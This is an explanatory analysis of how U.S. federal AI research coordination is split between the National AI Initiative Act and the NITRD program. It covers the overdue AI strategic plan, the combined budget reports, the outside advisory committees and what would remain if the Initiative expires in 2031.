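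The order uses "superintelligence" to mean everything that counts as artificial intelligence under section 9401(3) of title 15. That is the Act's definition, so the working group's subject is the same as before. The order's usage is much broader than the technology industry's, where the term usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities.

The order also left the legal definition unchanged "for now", according to Dickey in *AI by any other name*. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the order gave the President's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to draft a legal definition. Only Congress can change the wording of the Act, however, and Ted Lieu, who drafted one of the 2026 AI bills, has said that Congress will not adopt the term for AI in general.

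The Act names the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office, so the President cannot change its legal name. Section 5511 does not mention the AI working group, so NITRD could rename it without asking Congress. Other agencies have been less thorough about renaming. Giella found a State Department page that introduces a project as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times.

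The working group's page has dropped its old name and, as of October 2026, no longer mentions the Select Committee or the Machine Learning Subcommittee. In an earlier version, NITRD stated twice that the group supported tasks from both bodies. That version probably dates from 2023 or 2024, since it presents the 2023 strategic plan as current and lists a co-chair who had left the post by March 2025.

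The Select Committee may still give the group work, although the new page does not mention the committee. The page also omits the NITRD Subcommittee, and there is no reason to think that the group has left NITRD. It drops the nine priorities of the 2023 plan as well, including passages on equity and on the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Whoever rewrote the page may simply have wanted a short text without the last administration's policies, and may have made the cuts before the order on "Super Intelligence".

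The group's mandate comes from decisions of NSTC bodies, so an edit to a website could not end it. The new page also lists an April 2025 request for public comments on a new AI research plan among the group's activities. The Select Committee gave the group this kind of work in 2018, though the page does not identify who requested it this time.

As of October 2026, NITRD no longer tells the public that its AI group works for the Select Committee, but the edit is weaker evidence that the group has stopped doing so. The committee's own records from 2025 and 2026 are too sparse to settle the question. A current charter for the group or a dated assignment from the Select Committee would settle it. Even if the connection has ended, the group can still coordinate AI research under the NITRD Subcommittee, because section 5511 provides all the authority it needs.

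## Where the duties overlap: strategic plan, budget reports and outside advice

Both statutes call for strategic planning, a yearly report on spending and a committee of outside advisers. Congress assigned these duties to different people in each law, but NITRD's staff and agency experts do most of the work on the plans and reports for both.

| Duty | Responsible under the Act | Responsible under section 5511 | Who does the work |
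|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic plan | Interagency Committee | Heads of the participating agencies | AI working group and NITRD's Coordination Office |
| Budget report | Interagency Committee | OSTP director | NITRD Subcommittee and Coordination Office, in one document |
| Outside advice | National AI Advisory Committee | A committee that the President establishes | The Advisory Committee for the Act, the President's science council for NITRD |

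### What the strategic plan must contain

Section 9413(d)(2), in the U.S. Code, requires the Interagency Committee to develop a strategic plan for AI. The plan must set goals, priorities and metrics for how agencies will:

- decide which areas of AI research need federal leadership and money
- support long-term funding for research and education that cross disciplines
- support work on ethical, legal, environmental, safety, security, bias and other societal issues
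- provide researchers with curated, representative and privacy-protected data sets
- provide the computing, networking and data facilities that research needs
- coordinate federal AI education and workforce training
- coordinate the network of AI research institutes

The first plan was due by January 1, 2023, and the committee must update it at least every three years.

Section 5511, which Congress rewrote in 2017, is looser about timing but requires more detail. The heads of NITRD's participating agencies must develop strategic plans for the program and for emerging areas of computing research, and update them "as appropriate." Each plan must give near-term and long-term objectives, a schedule for reaching them and metrics for judging progress, and explain how the work complements what universities and companies are already doing. The agency heads must send their plans to two committees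 of Congress, whereas section 9413 does not require the Interagency Committee to send its AI plan to anyone.

A single AI plan could satisfy both laws if it had all these parts. Metrics would probably be the hardest, judging by OSTP's record in other fields. In its 2026 letter to OSTP, GAO cited a national plan for advanced manufacturing that left out specific metrics or the information to collect.

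### Three plans and a missing fourth

NITRD has contributed to every version of the AI plan. The task force that wrote the 2016 plan organized it around seven strategies. For the 2019 update, the AI working group sought public comments in September 2018 and prepared the draft. The update added an eighth strategy, on public-private partnerships. According to FedManager's *White House Updates AI Strategy*, OSTP wanted these partnerships to bring together government, industry and research universities. In *Updated R&D Strategic Plan Strengthens Federal Commitment to AI* (2019), the Center for Data Innovation welcomed the addition as a way to give researchers more access to data, facilities and expertise.

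The 2023 update to the strategic plan was the first under the Act. NITRD lists the February 2022 request for comments on it among the AI working group's activities. The plan came out on May 23, 2023, almost five months after the statutory deadline. It keeps still-relevant text from the earlier plans, describes the 2019 strategies as broadly valid and adds a ninth strategy, on international collaboration. In July 2024, NITRD published a progress report with examples of what agencies had funded between 2020 and 2024.

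The next update was due in 2026, on either January 1 (three years after the statutory deadline) or May 23 (three years after actual publication), and both dates have passed. The later date is arguably the more natural reading, since the Act requires an update of the plan "not less than every 3 years" and there was no plan under the Act until May 2023.

Work on a replacement began in good time. According to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), the Coordination Office asked for comments on OSTP's behalf on April 29, 2025, and received 332 relevant responses. The office asked how to rewrite the Biden administration's plan so that the United States would remain the leader in AI, and said the new version would cover federal research over the next three to five years.

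OSTP and the committee appear not to have issued that plan. The AI working group's page did not list it in October 2026, and neither did the main OSTP page in November. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that OSTP still owed an AI plan, most likely this one. An unpublished draft may exist, or the plan could be on an obscure page, though that would be an odd way to publish a national plan.

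Missing the deadline has no automatic legal consequence under section 9413, but it weakens other parts of the Act. Each year, the Interagency Committee is supposed to propose a coordinated AI budget to OMB that is large enough to meet the Initiative's goals and priorities, and the outside advisers are supposed to judge progress by the plan's metrics. Without a current plan, both have to work from the 2023 version, which the administration has said it wants to rewrite.

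### Could the AI Action Plan count?

The administration published a major AI document, the Action Plan, in July 2025, and the Act doesn't prescribe a title for the strategic plan. The Action Plan also covers some of the same topics as the strategic plan. For example, it recommends expanding researchers' access to private computing power, models and data through the National AI Research Resource pilot, a program run with NSF. The public also had more input into it. NITRD and NSF gathered 10,068 responses to a request for comments in February and March 2025.

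But the Action Plan does not match section 9413 well. White House advisers helped write it, while the Act assigns that job to the Interagency Committee. GAO describes its contents as recommended policy actions for agencies. The Act calls for something closer to a management tool, with metrics for evaluating agencies' work on each of the seven matters.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends publishing a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which also suggests that the Action Plan is not itself the update. AIP likewise read parts of the Action Plan as hints about priorities for a future update.

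OSTP has said so explicitly when it wanted a document to meet a legal requirement. The overview of the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy*, released in August 2026, cites the section of the CHIPS and Science Act that the strategy satisfies. No law requires such a statement, so its absence elsewhere would prove little on its own. But this comparison and the Action Plan's own recommendation together make it very hard to treat the Action Plan as the overdue update. The Interagency Committee could perhaps fix the problem with little effort by adopting the research parts of the Action Plan and adding goals and metrics for the seven matters.

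### Two budget reports in one document

The OSTP director must send Congress NITRD's annual report along with the President's budget. The report must describe the Program Component Areas and give three years of funding by agency and by area. It must also analyze the program's progress and how far the program has followed its outside advisers' recommendations.

The Interagency Committee must submit the Act's report within 90 days of the budget. The report covers two fiscal years instead of three and goes to seven House and eight Senate committees. It must summarize the Initiative's budget, break down the spending of six departments and agencies, and describe any AI research institutes they have established. These institutes are mostly university-based centers that NSF funds together with other agencies.

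The executive branch has combined the two reports. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 NITRD NAIIO Supplement* combines budget information for NITRD and the Initiative ("NAIIO" is the Initiative Office). The title page of an appendix, the Council's *FY2025 IWG Priorities and Associated Programs/Activities* (2024), credits both the NITRD Subcommittee and the Machine Learning Subcommittee. Combining the reports makes sense because agencies would otherwise have to report much of the same spending twice.

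The latest supplement on NITRD's website, for fiscal 2026, came out in May 2026. The National Science and Technology Council says it serves as the annual report under both laws. But its title no longer names the Initiative Office, and it lists only the NITRD Subcommittee as the author. It also cites the Act as a 2021 law in title 14 of the U.S. Code, which covers the Coast Guard, although the Act is in title 15.

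The report's lateness matters more than its wrong citation. The President sent the 2026 budget to Congress on May 2, 2025, so the report the Act requires was due by July 31, 2025, and it was at least nine months late. By then the administration had published its 2027 budget, in April 2026, according to the House Science Committee. A report on that budget was due by the end of July 2026 at the latest, and no supplement for 2027 has turned up on NITRD's website.

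The report also gives little detail on matters the Act specifies. For the research institutes, it provides only a link to an NSF page, which might lead readers to the information but is hardly a description of the institutes. NITRD's earlier online dashboard had a table of the institutes' funding by agency, with a total request of $72.3 million for fiscal 2025.

### Following Agriculture and NASA

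The two laws name different sets of agencies. The Agriculture Department is one of the six agencies in the Act's report, but Congress replaced it with the Justice Department on NITRD's list in 2017. NASA is on NITRD's list but not the Act's.

| 2026 request, in millions of dollars | Agriculture | NASA |
|---|---|---|
| AI Program Component Area | 92.0 | 4.0 |
| AI work in other areas | 7.3 | 7.6 |
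| Total AI research | 99.3 | 11.6 |
| All NITRD spending | 105.0 | 69.8 |

The Department of Agriculture's $99.3 million has to appear in the Act's report. Section 5511 no longer names the department, but the President or the OSTP director can add any agency they consider appropriate, so the figure also appears in NITRD's report. Leaving the department out would distort the AI total, because AI makes up about 95 percent of its computing research in the 2026 request.

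NITRD's report must include NASA's $11.6 million because NASA is on the list of agencies it has to cover. If that money supports the Initiative, the Act would require the Interagency Committee to include it in the overall budget but would not require a separate figure for it. In the combined supplement, NASA has its own row in the same tables as Agriculture. NASA accounts for only 0.4 percent of the total AI request, but if NITRD counted only the AI area, it would miss most of the agency's AI work, which is in data management.

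The research institutes are the exception. The Department of Agriculture contributed $40 million to them in fiscal 2023 and $8 million in 2024, and requested $4 million for 2025. The Act requires these figures, but the 2026 supplement leaves them out. NASA does not appear in the dashboard's institute table.

### What the AI total includes

The $2.8 billion AI request for 2026 includes about $636 million for the Defense Department and DARPA, a little over a fifth of the total. The tables have no row for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, whose research agency takes part in NITRD, so the total does not cover all federal AI research.

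The AI area and the AI work in other areas total $3.91 billion for fiscal 2024 and an estimated $4.19 billion for 2025. The 2026 request is about a third below the 2025 estimate. The supplement attributes the drop partly to a search for savings and partly to the budget process, in which agencies often spend more on high-priority research than they requested. The 2024 and 2025 figures also include some supplemental funding. Actual spending may fall much less than the request implies.

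NITRD's dashboard uses a different count, labeled "nondefense", and gives a 2025 request of $3.32 billion. The difference is clearest in fiscal 2024, for which the dashboard gives $2.98 billion and the supplement $3.91 billion. Defense AI research came to about $806 million that year, which would explain most of the gap. The label is probably not exact, however, since the dashboard's notes include a few Pentagon offices, such as the Missile Defense Agency. Comparing the dashboard's 2025 figure with the supplement's 2026 figure therefore gives a badly wrong estimate of the cut.

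These figures also predate the Act. NITRD began publishing AI totals with the fiscal 2020 budget because Trump's 2019 executive order called for a standard way to calculate them. The Act later gave the reporting a basis in law and added the institutes.

### Two sets of outside advisers

The Act's advisers are more specialized. According to the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, the Secretary of Commerce appoints members from universities, companies, nonprofits and federal laboratories. They advise the President and the Initiative Office on 13 topics, including the balance of funding, the effect of AI on workers and progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. They must also consider whether the strategic plan is helping the United States keep its lead. A subcommittee covers police use of AI, including facial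 recognition.

The committee's first report was due by January 1, 2022, but according to GAO, the committee was not established until April 2022. GAO still listed it in September 2025, without naming members or mentioning a recent meeting or report. Its legal mandate is intact, but it is unclear whether the committee is giving any advice.

NITRD's advisory committee has a narrower role. It must assess the program's progress, management and funding, and report to Congress at least once every three fiscal years. Presidents have given this role to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a general science advisory group. Executive Order 14177 (Federal Register, 2025) assigns it to the council under the name President's Innovation and Technology Advisory Committee. A White House order from Trump's first term and Biden's Executive Order 14007 did the same.

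Evidence of the council is easier to find than evidence of the AI committee. The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), a page from October, confirms that Trump has appointed the council's first members. Their appointment does not mean they have reviewed NITRD, which is one small duty among many. According to a summary by BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, the order set up the council for two years, so it would end in January 2027 unless the President extends it.

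The arrangement has another legal problem because section 5511 requires members from outside the federal government and says each chair must meet the same qualifications. According to GAO, the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology co-chairs the council, and Michael Kratsios holds that post as well as the OSTP directorship. Read literally, the statute does not allow him to chair NITRD's advisory committee. The committee is also supposed to give the OSTP director an "independent assessment," which Kratsios can hardly give himself. Having an outside member chair the council when it reviews NITRD could solve most of the problem.

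### What GAO's review can show

GAO's September 2025 review is the best official guide to who is responsible for what. Its auditors read five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents and found 94 current government-wide AI requirements. They then used laws, charters, agency documents and websites to describe ten oversight and advisory groups. They interviewed officials at Commerce and the General Services Administration, but OMB and OSTP declined to meet them. OSTP did provide written comments, so it had a chance to correct any mistakes about its own bodies.

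GAO described requirements and roles but did not check whether each group was meeting or whether agencies had met the requirements. For example, it lists including AI in federal efforts to increase workforce diversity as one of the Machine Learning Subcommittee's tasks. President Trump had ordered an end to federal diversity programs in January 2025, so this task almost certainly came from an older charter. The review is therefore good evidence of what these groups were once assigned to do, but weak evidence of what they were doing in 2025.

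### What would remain after 2031

One could reasonably argue that the overlap wastes effort. OSTP has few staff of its own, and the agencies' AI experts have research programs to run. In the spring of 2025, NITRD made two requests for public ideas within three months, each for a different AI plan, and said it would also consider the first set of responses for the second plan. Shared duties also make it harder to tell who is at fault when a plan is late. The Interagency Committee is legally responsible, OSTP wanted the new plan, and NITRD collected the comments.

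The case for keeping both laws is that NITRD provides resources the Act did not fund. Its member agencies already pay for a Coordination Office, and its budget categories already produce the figures required for the Act's report. The combined supplement shows that one set of work can meet two legal duties. But NITRD can supply only staff and data, and cannot make the White House approve a plan.

One way to test both arguments is to suppose that Congress lets the Initiative end as scheduled on January 1, 2031, and leaves section 5511 unchanged. Most of the staff work would continue. NITRD's Coordination Office could still collect AI spending figures, and the OSTP director would still have to send Congress an annual report. Agency heads could still write an AI plan under their power to plan for emerging areas, and NITRD would still need an outside advisory committee.

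If the Initiative ended, the requirements specific to AI would be at risk. Section 5511 doesn't set a three-year deadline for an AI plan or require such a plan to cover bias and environmental effects. Agriculture's place in the budget report would depend on the President or the OSTP director, and nobody would have to describe the research institutes. It is less clear what would happen to the National AI Advisory Committee. Section 9414 has no end date of its own, but much of the committee's advice concerns an Initiative that would no longer exist.

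The waste argument is therefore weaker than it looks, because ending the Initiative would save little work. The supply argument is stronger, but the Act currently adds little in practice. The strategic plan is overdue, the latest budget report has a link in place of the description of the institutes, and there is little recent record of the AI advisers' work. If this continues until 2031, the expiry of these duties would remove legal obligations that Congress could have enforced, but would change much less in the agencies' daily work.
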